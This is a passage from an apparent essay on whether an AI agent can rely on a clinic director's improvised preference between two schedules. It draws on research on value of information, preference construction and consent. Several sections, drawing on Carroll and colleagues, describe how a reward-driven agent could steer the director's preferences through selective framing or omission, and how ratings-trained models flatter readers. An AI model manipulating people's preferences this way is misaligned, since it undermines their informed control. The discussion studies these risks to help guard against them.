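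The textual signs were often bad measures, which may be why people seemed not to know what they wanted. For example, counting cautious phrases hardly predicted whether people thought a reply was safe. When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' opinions of each model, people who valued a quality gave somewhat higher scores to models that others considered strong in it. The effect was small, generally less than one point on the 100-point scale for a difference of one standard deviation in priority. Some of it may also arise because averaging many opinions gives a steadier measure than counting phrases.

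People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. Their rankings of the seven abstract qualities did not predict this. The clinic's agent would similarly learn more from a concrete statement like "nobody should wait more than 45 days" than from "fairness matters most to me". A director who says fairness matters most and chooses B may seem inconsistent, but might be using "fairness" to mean that the clinic should see urgent cases first.

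The agent should not expect to work out a director's trade-off weight from a handful of choices. Chen and colleagues found lasting differences in how much people valued length, but could not measure them reliably for individuals, who typically had six conversations each. When they estimated people's weights on various features from two random halves of each person's conversations, the two sets of estimates were almost unrelated (average correlation 0.02). Their simulations showed that a correlation this low is expected with so little data, even if the differences are real. Participants also stated their priorities only once, so the study cannot show whether those priorities were settled.

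### Checking the director's answer in one conversation

The easiest precaution is to include "no view yet" among the options when the agent first asks. If the director says "B", the agent can ask why. "Because everyone gets seen in about 12 days" would reveal a misunderstanding, as would a reason that fits A better than B. A good reason shows that the director has understood the schedules, but people can also give one for an option they rejected, as Wu's participants did.

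The agent could then move on to other business, such as staffing, and later ask about the schedules again with different wording and the options in reverse order. Making both changes at once saves a question. If the director chooses differently, the agent will not know which change was responsible, but it will have good reason to doubt the first answer. It could also ask about the scans if the clinic really has that decision to make, since a hypothetical question would take the director's time and might get an improvised answer.

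Passing these checks would not prove much. A director who answers at random has a one-in-two chance of matching the first answer on one check and a one-in-eight chance on three. A real director would probably do better by remembering the first answer and trying to be consistent.

Someone with a settled view can also fail the checks. In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, people's choices went against their own stated preferences 14% of the time. If a director with a settled view slips that often on each of three independent checks, the chance of failing at least one is 1 − 0.86³, or about 36%. The true rate of slips for people with settled views may be lower, since some people in the experiment probably did not have settled preferences.

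On these figures, a director answering at random is 3.6 times as likely to switch on a single check as one with a settled view, while the settled director is only 1.7 times as likely to give a matching reply. The agent therefore learns more from a switch than from a match, though neither is conclusive. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items to judge one rater's consistency, but no director will answer that many versions of a question about two schedules.

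For people who collect ratings, asking again mostly costs money. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. Asking the director again takes time and patience, and it may also reduce the director's vigilance, since answering an assistant's questions can make people check its work less carefully. Waiting a day before asking again would test stability better than anything the agent can do in one conversation. As the clinic is choosing a long-term schedule, a day's delay would probably do little harm.

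Each check also gives the director another chance to think, so the questions themselves may have helped to form a steady final answer. If they all focus on the 60-day wait, they could push the director towards A, and the agent might then mistake the result for a view the director held from the start. The agent should also explain that it is asking again because wording can affect people's answers. The director will then try harder to be consistent, which makes a matching reply less informative, but if the director still switches, the agent has even more reason to doubt the first answer.

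## How much information an improvised answer carries

Repeating and rewording a question gives the agent some idea of how far to trust "B, I suppose". But even a fairly trustworthy reply may not be worth much, because the agent could have picked a schedule without asking. The value of information is the expected gain from choosing after learning something, compared with choosing now. For a clarifying question, the agent also has to subtract the cost of asking:

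net value of asking = expected payoff of the best act after the reply − expected payoff of the best act now − cost of asking

Suppose the agent estimates from the director's past decisions that the director would, on reflection, favour A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The agent earns 10 points for choosing the schedule the director would favour and none for choosing the other. If it acts now, its best choice is A, which earns 6 points on average. A reply that is always right would raise this to 10, so the question is worth asking if asking loses the agent less than 4 points.

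Suppose the reply is right only 70% of the time. Of 100 directors like this one, 60 would favour A on reflection, and 42 of them say "A" while 18 say "B". The other 40 would favour B, and 28 of them say "B" while 12 say "A". When the agent hears "B", there is a 28 in 46 chance, or 61%, that B is right, so the agent should switch to B. By following the reply, it makes the right choice for 70 directors instead of 60, an average gain of 1 point.

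If the reply is right 60% of the time, 24 of the 48 directors who say "B" really would favour B. The agent has no reason to switch, so the reply adds nothing. Less accurate replies add nothing either, unless they are wrong so often that the agent could do better by doing the opposite.

| How often the reply is right | Payoff if the agent weighs the reply | Gain over acting now | Payoff if the agent simply obeys |
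|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| 70% | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| 60% | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 50% | 6 | 0 | 5 |

An agent that follows a coin-flip reply as if it were certain gets 5 points, which is worse than not asking. This is because it ignores the modest reason it already had to choose A.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, proved more generally that a robot which treats each order as evidence about what a person wants, and then picks the best act, does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. The two behave identically only if the person never gives a mistaken order. But the proof assumes that the robot has a good model of the person, and obeying can be better when the model leaves out something the person cares about. A director might say "B" because schedule A would exhaust the nurses, and an agent that had never considered the nurses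 would be wrong to discount the reply. Whether the agent would be entitled to override the director is a separate matter.

The agent rarely knows how accurate a reply is. Suppose it thinks the director either has a settled view and reports it correctly, or picks a letter at random. If the chance of a settled view is s, the reply is right with probability (1 + s)/2, which exceeds 60% only when s is above 20%. If asking takes a point off the payoff, s has to be above 40% for the question to be worth asking. By Converse's estimate, fewer than 20% of voters had a real opinion on power and housing, so a question like his would not have been worth asking with these payoffs.

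Errors may also all go in one direction. Suppose the wording pushes people towards B, so that everyone who would prefer B says so, but half of those who would prefer A say "B" too. The reply is still right 70% of the time and still worth 1 point. But an "A" makes it certain that A is right, whereas a "B" raises the probability that B is right only from 40% to 57%. An agent that knew which option its wording favoured could therefore learn much more from an answer for the other option.

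### An agent that calculates whether to ask

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an agent that makes this kind of calculation during a conversation. Their method, called REVOIR, works roughly as follows:

1. A language model writes several guesses about what the user wants and scores how well each fits the conversation so far. The scores become the agent's beliefs.
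2. The model drafts some questions. For each question, it simulates the reply of a user who holds each of the guessed intents.
3. After each simulated reply, it updates its beliefs, drafts a response and estimates how well that response would serve the user. It averages these estimates and subtracts the cost of the question and the reply, such as the effort of reading and writing long messages.
4. It asks the best question if the result is higher than the value of acting immediately. Otherwise it acts.

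In the clinic, the agent might start with a weight of 0.6 on the director wanting A and 0.4 on the director wanting B. Its simulated directors would presumably report what they want, so it would expect 10 points after asking, compared with 6 for acting now. It would then ask even if asking took 3 points off its score. If the real director's replies are right 70% of the time, asking raises the expected score by only 1 point before that deduction.

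Nguyen-Hien and colleagues define "value of information" slightly differently, as the expected payoff of acting after the reply, without subtracting the payoff of acting now. By that definition, a perfect reply from the director is worth 10 points and a useless one is worth 6. The difference doesn't affect REVOIR's decisions, because REVOIR compares this figure with the payoff of acting now before it asks. But the figure on its own would make a useless question look valuable.

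The paper's appendix does make the subtraction, and proves that the difference cannot be negative for an agent that updates its beliefs correctly and picks the best of a fixed set of acts. The agent's beliefs after the possible replies average out to its present beliefs, so if it ignored the reply and kept to one act, its expected payoff would be the same as before it asked. Being able to switch to a better act after the reply therefore cannot lower its expected payoff. The agent that obeys a coin flip loses a point because it doesn't update correctly.

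REVOIR also covers cases where users can correct the agent after it acts. If corrections take little effort, the agent can learn as much from giving a provisional answer as from asking a question. In one experiment, the method estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the weight of its leading guess. In the clinic, that chance would be 40%. But a director with no view may accept either schedule, and the agent could then mistake silence for approval.

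Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions and on simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. In the cooking tasks, it satisfied 56% of preferences for unfamiliar users and 59% for users whose profiles it had seen as examples. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% while asking about five times as many questions as REVOIR. An agent that always asked did about six percentage points worse than REVOIR.

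The factual questions allowed a comparison with a version of REVOIR that tries to reduce uncertainty whether or not this improves its answer. With a small language model, this version asked up to nine questions per conversation and scored just under 0.54 for correctness, while REVOIR scored 0.55 with fewer than six. The difference is small, but there was little room to improve, since an assistant that had seen the correct answer and put it in its own words scored only 0.62. It makes sense that REVOIR needed fewer questions, because reducing uncertainty doesn't always change the best choice. Learning that the director's trade-off weight is one and not two would make the agent less uncertain, but B is better at both weights.

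When users could correct its answers, REVOIR needed only two to four questions and corrections in total to reach similar scores. Every other method in this test, which used the same small model, needed more questions and corrections than before. Ordinary reasoning models asked few questions, and even fewer when they had more time to think.

The experiments used simulated users that had a definite intent. In the factual task, the simulated user dismissed a question it could not answer. Dismissing the question would have been much more useful to the clinic's agent than a guess. REVOIR also coped well with an inattentive simulated user, but even that user had an intent, which the director may lack.

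### When a question costs more than it tells

An answer can be worth more if it also helps the assistant guess the user's other preferences. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) models a user with a set of yes-or-no preferences. Each user belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes, but each preference has some chance of differing from the group's. The assistant asks about some preferences and guesses the rest. The user gains a point for each preference the assistant gets right and loses a point for each question. The point gained by asking about a preference is therefore cancelled by the point lost, so a question helps the user only if the answer improves the assistant's guesses about other preferences.

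With ten preferences and two groups of equal size, an assistant that asks nothing gets half the preferences right, for a score of 5. If each preference has a 10% chance of differing from the group's, asking one question raises the expected score to about 7.4. If the chance is 40%, asking one question lowers it to about 4.7, because one preference is then a poor predictor of the other nine.

Park and colleagues use "noise" to mean this chance of departing from the group, not unreliable replies. In their model, users know their own preferences and always report them correctly. If users answered by tossing a coin, asking a question would lower the score from 5 to 4, however closely their tastes were linked.

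In the model, when one group is much larger, an assistant often does best on average by not asking and assuming that everyone belongs to that group, which serves the minority badly. In data on 5,000 people's tastes in sushi, with a lower penalty for each question, asking about four of ten kinds gave the best average result. Asking about nine or all ten was better once the researchers gave enough weight to the people the assistant served worst. The clinic's agent faces a similar risk if it gets its 0.6 from what other directors have chosen. It may most need an answer from a director with unusual values, yet be most likely to overrule that director.

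Accurate replies can still make an assistant's answer worse if it uses them badly. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models from 2024 and 2025 on ten sets of problems, ranging from mathematics to social reasoning. The simulated users had fixed preferences about how the model should explain its answer, such as how much technical language to use. They answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and problem set (29%), the model's answers matched these preferences less well on average when it tried to discover them than when it gave a generic answer. The 29% is a share of these averages, not of individual conversations.

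Information would never have negative value for an ideal agent, so these models must have used what they learned badly. Li and colleagues suggest that the models changed parts of their answers that already suited the user. The models also asked an average of only about 1.5 questions out of a possible five, and asking more was associated with better results. But forcing them to ask more made their answers to mathematics and science problems match users' preferences less well. Personalising also led them to solve fewer problems. They solved 65% when they answered normally, 62% when they had the user's full preferences from the start, and 60% when they had to ask.

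### A user who is still learning

REVOIR, PrefDisco and the model from Park and colleagues all assume that the user has a fixed intent before the first question. A reply is then right if it matches the intent, and the only problem is how to find that intent. The assumption is common even in work that appears to reject it. The title of *Preference Construction*, a 2025 paper on choosing a series of questions, refers to constructing a model of someone's preferences, and the paper's method is meant to find the person's "true preference model". Saracay and colleagues, like Kim and colleagues, let their simulated users become aware of new preferences but not change their minds about them.

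*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) relaxes part of the assumption. In its setup, a human has several options with unknown average rewards, like a row of slot machines, and learns about them only by trying them. In each round, the human suggests an option and a robot decides which one to use. The human then sees the reward, but the robot sees only the human's suggestions. Because the human is still learning, their early suggestions are poor evidence of what is best for them.

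In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, a robot that understood how the human was learning improved the results of all four learning strategies that left clear room for improvement. A robot that assumed the human already knew the best option produced worse results than no help for four of the five strategies tested, including one that was nearly optimal by itself. One reason is that early bad luck can put a human off a good option. If the robot then keeps repeating the human's most frequent choice, the human can't find out that the other option is better.

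Chan and colleagues also measured what the robot could infer from five of the human's choices. For three of the five strategies, a robot that assumed the human already knew what they wanted ended up with a worse estimate of the rewards than it had before seeing any choices. Like the agent that obeys a coin flip, it would have done better to ignore the evidence.

The best learners were not the easiest humans to help. Someone who repeats a choice after a win and switches after a loss does rather badly alone. But the robot can tell from each choice whether the last one paid off, and with its help this simple strategy did almost as well as the best unaided one. A reply's value depends on how much it reveals about the person's experience. The clinic's agent could learn more from "The first month went badly" than from "I still prefer B".

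If the clinic could try each schedule a month at a time, the director would be a little like this learner. But Chan and colleagues' options have true average rewards that don't depend on how the human learns about them, whereas a month under schedule B would not settle the director's trade-off weight.

### When there is no right answer to match

The director may have no settled answer for the agent to learn. If the weight remains anywhere between three and five after careful thought, no fact about the director's preferences makes "B" right or wrong, so it would be meaningless to say that the reply is right 70% of the time. The agent can still calculate a value of information, but it first has to decide what the reply should predict.

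The clinic calculation used the view that the director would reach after reflection, and it still works if reflection sometimes ends without a ranking. Suppose reflection would lead to A with probability 0.3, to B with probability 0.2 and to no ranking with probability 0.5. When there is no ranking, the agent might treat both schedules as equally acceptable, so its choice would not affect the payoff. A reply that always revealed the result of reflection would then be worth 2 points instead of 4. A reply that was right in 70% of the cases with a ranking would be worth half a point. This treatment is a simplification, since a director with incomplete preferences does not consider the schedules equally good.

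A more serious problem is that the director may reach different views after reflection. Depending on which example the director considers first, reflection might lead to B seven times in ten or only three times in ten. The probability in the calculation would then depend on how the agent ran the conversation. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a review of work on how people form preferences, concludes that eliciting a preference influences how it forms. An agent that both guided the director's reflection and predicted its outcome could make its own prediction come true.

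Another possible target is how satisfied the director will be later. Its advantage is that the agent can eventually check it, by asking the director a year after the clinic adopts a schedule. But people often get used to what they have. If the director's satisfaction after a year would be 8 out of 10 with either schedule, asking beforehand which one they prefer could not improve it.

Aiming at later satisfaction also rewards an agent for changing what people want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If an AI system shows him one anyway, he rates it −100 but becomes a believer, and he rates each later one +100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will turn him into a conspiracy theorist if there are more than two rounds. In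 the clinic, an agent could do something similar by reporting the excellent average every month and never mentioning the patients who waited 60 days.

Judging everything by Bob's original preferences avoids this if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories, but if he starts out believing them, it gives the system an incentive to keep him believing. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible targets for a system to optimize when people's preferences can change, and find that each one either encourages influence that people may not want or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the best policy.

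The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has proposed a target that leaves less room for influence. *One-step hypothetical preferences* points out that people can bring many of their preferences to mind only when prompted. An AI system could therefore estimate how someone would react to each of many short prompts, such as a question from a friend, if that prompt were the first they met within, say, a week. Some prompts would raise problems the person had never considered. They are kept short to reveal the person's values while changing those values as little as possible. Armstrong contrasts this with asking what people would want if they were smarter.

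The agent could, for example, estimate the share of possible first questions to which the director would answer "B". Any actual reply would then be a sample, even if the director had made it up on the spot. If the agent began by treating every share from none to all as equally likely, one "B" would raise its estimate from one half to two thirds. Asking again would not provide a second sample, because the director would no longer be hearing the question for the first time.

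Armstrong expects answers to contradict each other depending on wording and timing, more so for new problems than for familiar ones. But he doesn't expect them to be random, and he thinks the pattern of contradictions is informative. When a reader asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force a choice, he replied that they do a bit of both. It is hard to decide how much each question should count. If 60 wordings lead to "B" and 40 to "A", the result of a majority vote would depend on which wordings were on the list, and the agent would probably write that list.

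The director's view after reflection seems the best target for the clinic, because reflection gives the director a chance to correct misunderstandings and hasty reactions. The agent would have to allow for the possibility that reflection might not produce a ranking, and that different starting points might lead to different views. Later satisfaction is easier to observe but also easier to manipulate. Armstrong's questions would be a useful check, since an answer that changes with every wording gives the agent little evidence of what the director would prefer after reflection.

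### What the reply still reveals

Even an improvised "B" can narrow down the director's values if the director understood the schedules and gave the question some thought. It suggests that at least one of the weights the director takes seriously is below the break-even figure of 3.9, but not that all of them are.

This matters when the agent uses the answer elsewhere. Suppose it has to choose between the two plans for booking scans, where the plan with one long wait is better at any weight below 4.5. If the agent took "B" to mean a single weight below 3.9, it would confidently choose that plan. But if the director's weights range from three to five, they settle neither the choice between the scan plans nor the choice between the schedules.

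The reply is also evidence that the director doesn't hold certain fixed rules. A director who believed that no patient should ever wait 60 days would probably have rejected B at once, so the agent can infer that this director sees long waits as a drawback to weigh rather than something to forbid outright. If the director had answered "Not B, nobody should wait that long", the agent could have ruled out every other schedule with a wait of 60 days or more, even without knowing how the director would rank the rest.

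The reasons a person gives are often more useful than the option they pick. Suppose the director says, "B, I suppose, as long as it isn't an urgent patient who waits 60 days." The choice of B may be little better than a guess, but the agent has learned of a concern it can act on. It might find a schedule that reserves early appointments for urgent patients, and the director might value this schedule at 9 points whether they would have favoured A or B. The remark alone would then have raised the payoff from 6 to 9. With only A and B to choose from, a reply had to be right 90% of the time to be worth as much.

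People can improvise reasons too, as Wu's participants did, but a concern about urgent patients is easier to check than a trade-off weight. The agent can see whether the clinic already gives these patients priority, or whether the director has raised the subject before. The concern is also likely to be more stable, as basic values tend to be.

How the agent records the reply affects what it can learn from it later. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), which classifies tools for creating things with AI, finds that current systems almost never distinguish tentative preferences from firm intentions and rarely keep a record of what the user wants that the user can inspect and revise. An agent that stores "the director prefers B" may treat a hesitant answer as a settled policy six months later. A more accurate record would include the question as the agent worded it, the hesitant reply and the concern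 about urgent patients.

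## Whether an improvised answer gives permission to act

A reply can be poor evidence of what the director wants and still be an instruction. The case for treating "B, I suppose" as permission runs as follows:

1. The agent disclosed the trade-off fairly.
2. The director understood it and replied "B".
3. When a competent, informed person with authority over a matter says what to do, the reply authorises the act.
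4. So the agent may adopt schedule B.

Assuming the disclosure was fair and the director understood it, the argument depends on whether the director's reply authorises the act even if the director had no preference until the agent asked.

### Authority without a settled preference

People have a right to decide matters that are theirs, even when they have no settled preference. A homeowner who has never thought about the colour of the front door can say "green", and the painter may then paint it green. If permission required a settled preference, somebody else would have to judge when the homeowner had thought long enough, and would gain a good deal of control over the door. An agent that refused to adopt B because the director's preference seemed too new would be claiming the same control over the clinic.

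Patients often consent to treatment based on preferences they form in the consulting room. *Beyond Information* (Epstein and Peters, 2009), a commentary for doctors, describes two men with localised prostate cancer choosing between radiotherapy, surgery and watchful waiting, with no compelling evidence for any of them. One man fears that surgery can spread cancer, and the other wants surgery to have all the cancer removed. Both construct a preference from more basic beliefs. Their doctors can sway them by mentioning a favoured option first, presenting it as the moderate choice, or changing their tone of voice. If preferences formed this way could never support consent, much of the treatment of serious illness would lack valid consent.

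Yet Epstein and Peters do not think every "yes" is enough to act on. Seriously ill patients may agree when a doctor asks if they "want everything done", even though "everything" might be undesirable. They suggest that doctors ask themselves whether the patient has shown an understanding of the options, whether they as doctors have framed those options in more than one way, and how their own feelings have affected the patient's preference. These suggestions were untested when the commentary appeared, and the commentary leaves open how a doctor would know whether a preference had formed well or badly. Medicine therefore supports acting on an improvised preference only if the person asking has taken care over how it formed.

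A patient who refuses surgery for a poor reason bears the result, but when the director chooses a schedule, the clinic's patients do the waiting. The director's right to choose comes with the job and covers only schedules that someone in that job may impose. If the clinic has promised its patients that nobody will wait more than 45 days, the director's "B", however firm, cannot authorise the agent to break that promise.

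### When the wording decides

Suppose the agent could describe the schedules in two equally fair ways, and the director would answer "B" to one description and "A" to the other. By picking a description, the agent has in effect picked the schedule, perhaps without meaning to, and the director's reply then gives that choice authority.

This objection needs some care, because many good permissions depend on accidents. A director who had slept badly, or who tossed a coin, might also have answered differently. But the director who tosses a coin has chosen to let it decide, while a director swayed by the agent's wording doesn't know that the wording had any effect. This ignorance is what weakens the permission, so the agent can partly fix the problem by describing the schedules both ways and saying that the answer may depend on the description. A director who then says, "Either is fine, go with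 B," has knowingly accepted the agent's influence. That is close to delegating the choice, which a director may do.

The objection also varies in strength. If nine out of ten fair wordings would lead to "B", the agent's choice of wording probably made little difference, but if only five would, it may have determined the answer.

*Knowing What You Want* describes three ways an asker can distort a reply when values are not well formed. Each affects permission differently. A confusing question causes random error. If the agent's explanation was so muddled that the director picked a letter blindly, neither of them really made the choice. A hint about the "correct" response causes systematic error, and the complaint that the asker made the choice is strongest here. The agent might hint at B just by calling it "the optimised schedule". A question can also produce unduly extreme judgments by suggesting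 that the person's opinion is clearer than it is. The director may really lean towards B, but the agent then thinks it has permission for much more than one schedule.

The chapter warns that people who act on improvised answers may act when caution would be better, or hold back when they should act. The agent can't avoid this problem by giving no cues. Fischhoff and colleagues point out that people working out what they want look for cues in a world that may be indifferent, helpful or manipulative. A counsellor who wants to help and an advertiser who wants to sell both need to know which cues affect the answer.

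### An agent that gains from the reply

An agent that earns a higher score for a lower average wait gains if the director says "B". An agent rewarded for the director's approval can also gain from influencing the answer, and Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical model that shows why.

In the standard model of a learning agent, a fixed reward function scores each act in each situation. Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for the person's cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of θ has its own reward function. If s is the state of the world and a is the system's act, the probability of what comes next is

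T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

The act can therefore change both the world and the standard the person will use to judge the result. When no action is best by every standard the person could come to hold, the situation is "normatively ambiguous", and the designer has to decide which standard to apply.

The clinic's choice is ambiguous in this sense. Suppose the director would settle on a trade-off weight of three if the agent talked about the nineteen shorter waits, and a weight of five if it talked about the long one. Compared with A, schedule B is 36 days better at a weight of three and 48 days worse at a weight of five. If the agent is scored on the value of the chosen schedule by the director's final standard, with A counting as zero, it scores 36 by leading the director to three and adopting B, but at most zero by leading the director to five. So it will steer the director towards B without saying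 anything false, and the director will sincerely approve.

Carroll and colleagues think this target resembles the usual way of training language models on human ratings, because people rate each reply after reading it. A model can earn a better rating by flattering the reader, sounding authoritative or leaving things out.

Using the person's original standard does not reliably solve the problem. In another of their examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to become one, and keeps encouraging him even after he finds that he hates the life. Limiting how far ahead the system plans does not solve the problem either. A short horizon rules out influence that takes a long time to work, but a system that plans only one step ahead will still choose clickbait, which gets attention immediately but loses trust over time. Similarly, the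 clinic's agent could steer the director within a single question.

The model fits the director imperfectly. It assigns a definite reward function to each cognitive state, but the director starts with a range of acceptable weights. It also measures influence against what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Without the question, the director would have had no view on these schedules, so any question that led to a view would count as influence. Carroll and colleagues accept that some influence is good, as in teaching or therapy, so finding influence does not show that the permission is bad.

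They propose a cautious test for acceptable influence. The system's behaviour must be at least as good as doing nothing by every standard the person could reach:

EU_θ(system) ≥ EU_θ(nothing) for every θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total reward by the standard θ. Among the courses of action that pass, the system must not choose one if another is better by some standard and worse by none.

If the agent does nothing, everyone keeps waiting 30 days. The table shows how much each schedule would improve on that for twenty patients, in days, with the twentieth patient's days multiplied by the director's weight.

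| Schedule | Weight of three | Weight of five |
|---|---|---|
| A | 264 | 288 |
| B | 300 | 240 |

Both schedules are much better than doing nothing at either weight, and neither is better than the other at both weights, so the test allows either schedule. This gives some support to acting on "B, I suppose". Even if the agent's wording produced that reply, the director still chose a schedule that improves on the present one at any weight from three to five. But if the clinic were already running A, doing nothing would mean keeping A, and B would fail the test because it is worse than A at a weight of five.

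Carroll and colleagues admit that in many settings only inaction will pass. At the clinic, a change can pass because the present schedule is so bad. The test is also limited to standards that the director could come to hold. It leaves out the standard of the twentieth patient, for whom B is no improvement because the wait rises from 30 days to 60.

### Five conditions for acceptable influence

*Constructive Alignment*, by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, starts from the view that AI systems will inevitably shape what people want, and asks which kinds of shaping are acceptable. It proposes five conditions:

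- Inner coherence: the system should not set a person's short-term wants against their goals, commitments and deeper values.
- Reflective endorsement: at the end of the period, the person should approve of how things went.
- Bounded influence: the system should not move the person's preferences too far or too fast, compared with a baseline such as minimal intervention.
- Epistemic integrity: the system should not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
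- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

The condition about options gives the clinic's agent the clearest guidance. If the agent doubts that the director has a settled view, it has reason to adopt B in a form the clinic can easily reverse.

Reflective endorsement is more doubtful, because the person judges from the preferences they hold at the end, which the system may have shaped. The agent that led the director to a weight of three would pass this condition. Kanwal and Tran want the conditions to work together, so bounded influence might rule out this agent. But they measure influence as the distance between a person's average preferences under the system and under the baseline. If the agent picks at random between a wording that leads to a weight of three and one that leads to five, the average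 weight is four. If the baseline is also four, the measured influence is zero, even though the wording decides the schedule every time. A director who would have had no definite weight if nobody had asked also has no obvious baseline.

Epistemic integrity rules out only factual error, so a slanted selection of true facts still satisfies it. Kanwal and Tran model framing separately, as part of an "interaction structure" that designers and institutions control. That separation suits an agent whose questions come from a fixed form, but the clinic's agent writes its own questions, so it controls both the framing and the act.

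Kanwal and Tran present the conditions as one possible set and do not specify how to measure most of the quantities or where to set the limits. An agent could use the list to look for faults in how it asked, but could not yet use it to certify that a particular reply is valid permission.

### A reply as a commitment

Perhaps the director's reply matters less for the preference it reports than for the reason it creates. In "Hard Choices" (2017), Ruth Chang argues that hard choices are those between options that are on a par. At the end of the paper, in a passage quoted in Philosophy Break's *Ruth Chang on Making Difficult Life Decisions*, she writes that people facing such choices have the power to create "will-based reasons". When their existing reasons do not settle the matter, they can commit to one option and thereby gain a new reason for it.

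*Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity* (Chang, 2009) uses this idea to explain why some people have most reason to work on Wall Street and others to teach or go scuba diving. Facts about their psychology don't seem to explain the difference fully, since a career also expresses who someone is. On this view, people can make it true by an act of will that they have most reason to take one path.

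A commitment of this kind differs from a promise. Under an existing norm, people have a reason to do what they promise, and making the promise triggers that reason. In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, Chang argues that the commitments people make in love work differently, because they do not trigger reasons that already existed.

If the director says, "I've decided that this clinic will put the typical patient first, and I'll answer for the long waits," that may be a commitment, which would give the director a reason for B that careful thought about the schedules could not have supplied. "B, I suppose" sounds much more like what Philosophy Break, describing Chang's view, calls drifting, in which people let the world decide for them and do not stand behind anything.

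In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang grants that the power to create a reason by willing something seems mysterious, and finds that social norms, human interests and values do not adequately explain it. One worry is that people could justify any whim by committing to it. Chang limits the power to cases where other reasons do not settle the choice, so it cannot make a plainly worse schedule acceptable. But a director who wrongly thinks that the other reasons do not settle the choice could still feel entitled to commit.

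Everyday resolutions make the idea less strange. *The Normative Power of Resolutions* gives the example of a friend who does yoga at six in the morning "because last night I told myself I would". That seems a good explanation, even if the friend no longer feels the force of the original reasons at six o'clock. However, the resolution affects only the friend, who loses an hour's sleep. A commitment to B may give the director a reason to keep to it, but it doesn't follow that the patient who waits 60 days has any reason to accept the schedule.

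According to the same paper, philosophers have treated consent, like promising and commitment, as a power of this sort. But consent changes what someone else may do, whereas a commitment changes what the person making it has reason to do. The director can therefore let the agent adopt B without committing to B, just as the homeowner can let the painter use green without caring about the door. The permission still holds without a commitment, but the director has less reason to keep to B if it loses its appeal.

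### How long a constructed preference lasts

Choosing B might itself make the director prefer it. Kanwal and Tran review many experiments, dating back to the 1950s, in which people came to value an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it. They report that this happens most often when the initial preference is weak or uncertain, as the director's is.

These experiments usually ask people to rate some items, choose between two with similar ratings, and then rate them all again. The economist Keith Chen and the psychologist Jane Risen pointed out that the gap between the two items can grow even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose someone's liking for one poster is always 7 out of 10 and for another always 6, but each rating varies a little. On the first occasion, both posters happen to get 6.5. When choosing, the person usually picks the poster they really like more. The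 next ratings will average 7 and 6, so choosing appears to have created a one-point gap that was there all along. A fairer test includes people who rate the items twice before choosing. If the gap also grows between those two ratings, the choice can't have caused it.

This criticism weakens the older evidence but doesn't show that choices never change preferences. In other experiments, researchers avoided this problem by secretly swapping people's choices, since a swapped choice isn't evidence of what the person already liked. Some of those swaps still affected later choices.

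Any change may be brief. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) asked 28 students to imagine looking for a job in marketing. The students rated how desirable various features were and how much weight they gave to salary, holidays, commute and office. They then chose between two offers. One came with a private office and an 18-minute commute, and the other with a higher salary and more holiday but a cubicle and a 35-minute commute. The students rated the features again immediately after choosing and once more a week later.

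By the time the students chose a job, their ratings had shifted in its favour. Those who picked the better-paid job, for example, now rated its salary more highly and its cubicle less harshly. A week later, the desirability ratings were no longer significantly different from the original ones, though with only 28 students, this doesn't prove that the ratings had fully returned to their starting levels.

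The weights, the closest thing in the experiment to the director's missing trade-off weight, returned less neatly to their original values. Before the choice, students gave an average weight of 5.7 out of 8 both to the features that would later favour their chosen job and to those that would count against it. Just after choosing, the averages were 5.9 and 4.6. A week later, they were 5.2 and 4.8. The gap shrank from 1.3 to 0.4 mainly because the favourable features lost weight, while the unfavourable ones regained only 0.2.

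In a second experiment, 82 students made two such choices and rated the features again about 10 to 15 minutes later. In three of the four groups of choosers, the ratings were back near their starting level. They stayed shifted in the largest group, the 63% of students who had chosen the better-paid job with the long commute. Simon and colleagues suggest that giving up comfort for money may have made those students think about the choice differently, but they have no clear explanation.

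The statistical problem with the older experiments can't easily explain this rise and fall. If choosing had only revealed fixed preferences, the later ratings should have favoured the chosen job as strongly as those made at the time. But a passing mood could have affected both the choice and the ratings made straight afterwards. The wording also differed, since only the questionnaire at the point of decision named the companies.

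The students mostly chose the option they had already leaned towards, and the temporary shift strengthened that leaning. Simon and colleagues think the shift helps people decide without binding them in later decisions. But people may regret a choice once the option has lost its extra appeal. A director who says "B" on Monday might find the case for B much less convincing by Friday.

Simon and colleagues expect shifts to last longer when the features are new to the person or when the decision keeps coming back to mind. Both apply to the director, who has never faced this trade-off and will hear from patients about it for months. The students also had nothing at stake. In another study by Hoeffler and Ariely, preferences became more stable when people made repeated choices. The evidence therefore doesn't show how long the director's preference for B will last, so the agent shouldn't assume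 it will last beyond the conversation.

Giving permission is an act by the director. The permission stands until the director withdraws it or the agent reaches the limits set on it, even if the preference behind it fades. Otherwise the painter would lose the right to finish the door each time the homeowner's taste wavered. But those limits should still allow for fading preferences, because a permission that runs for a year will probably outlast the state of mind in which the director gave it.

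### One schedule, similar choices or a standing rule

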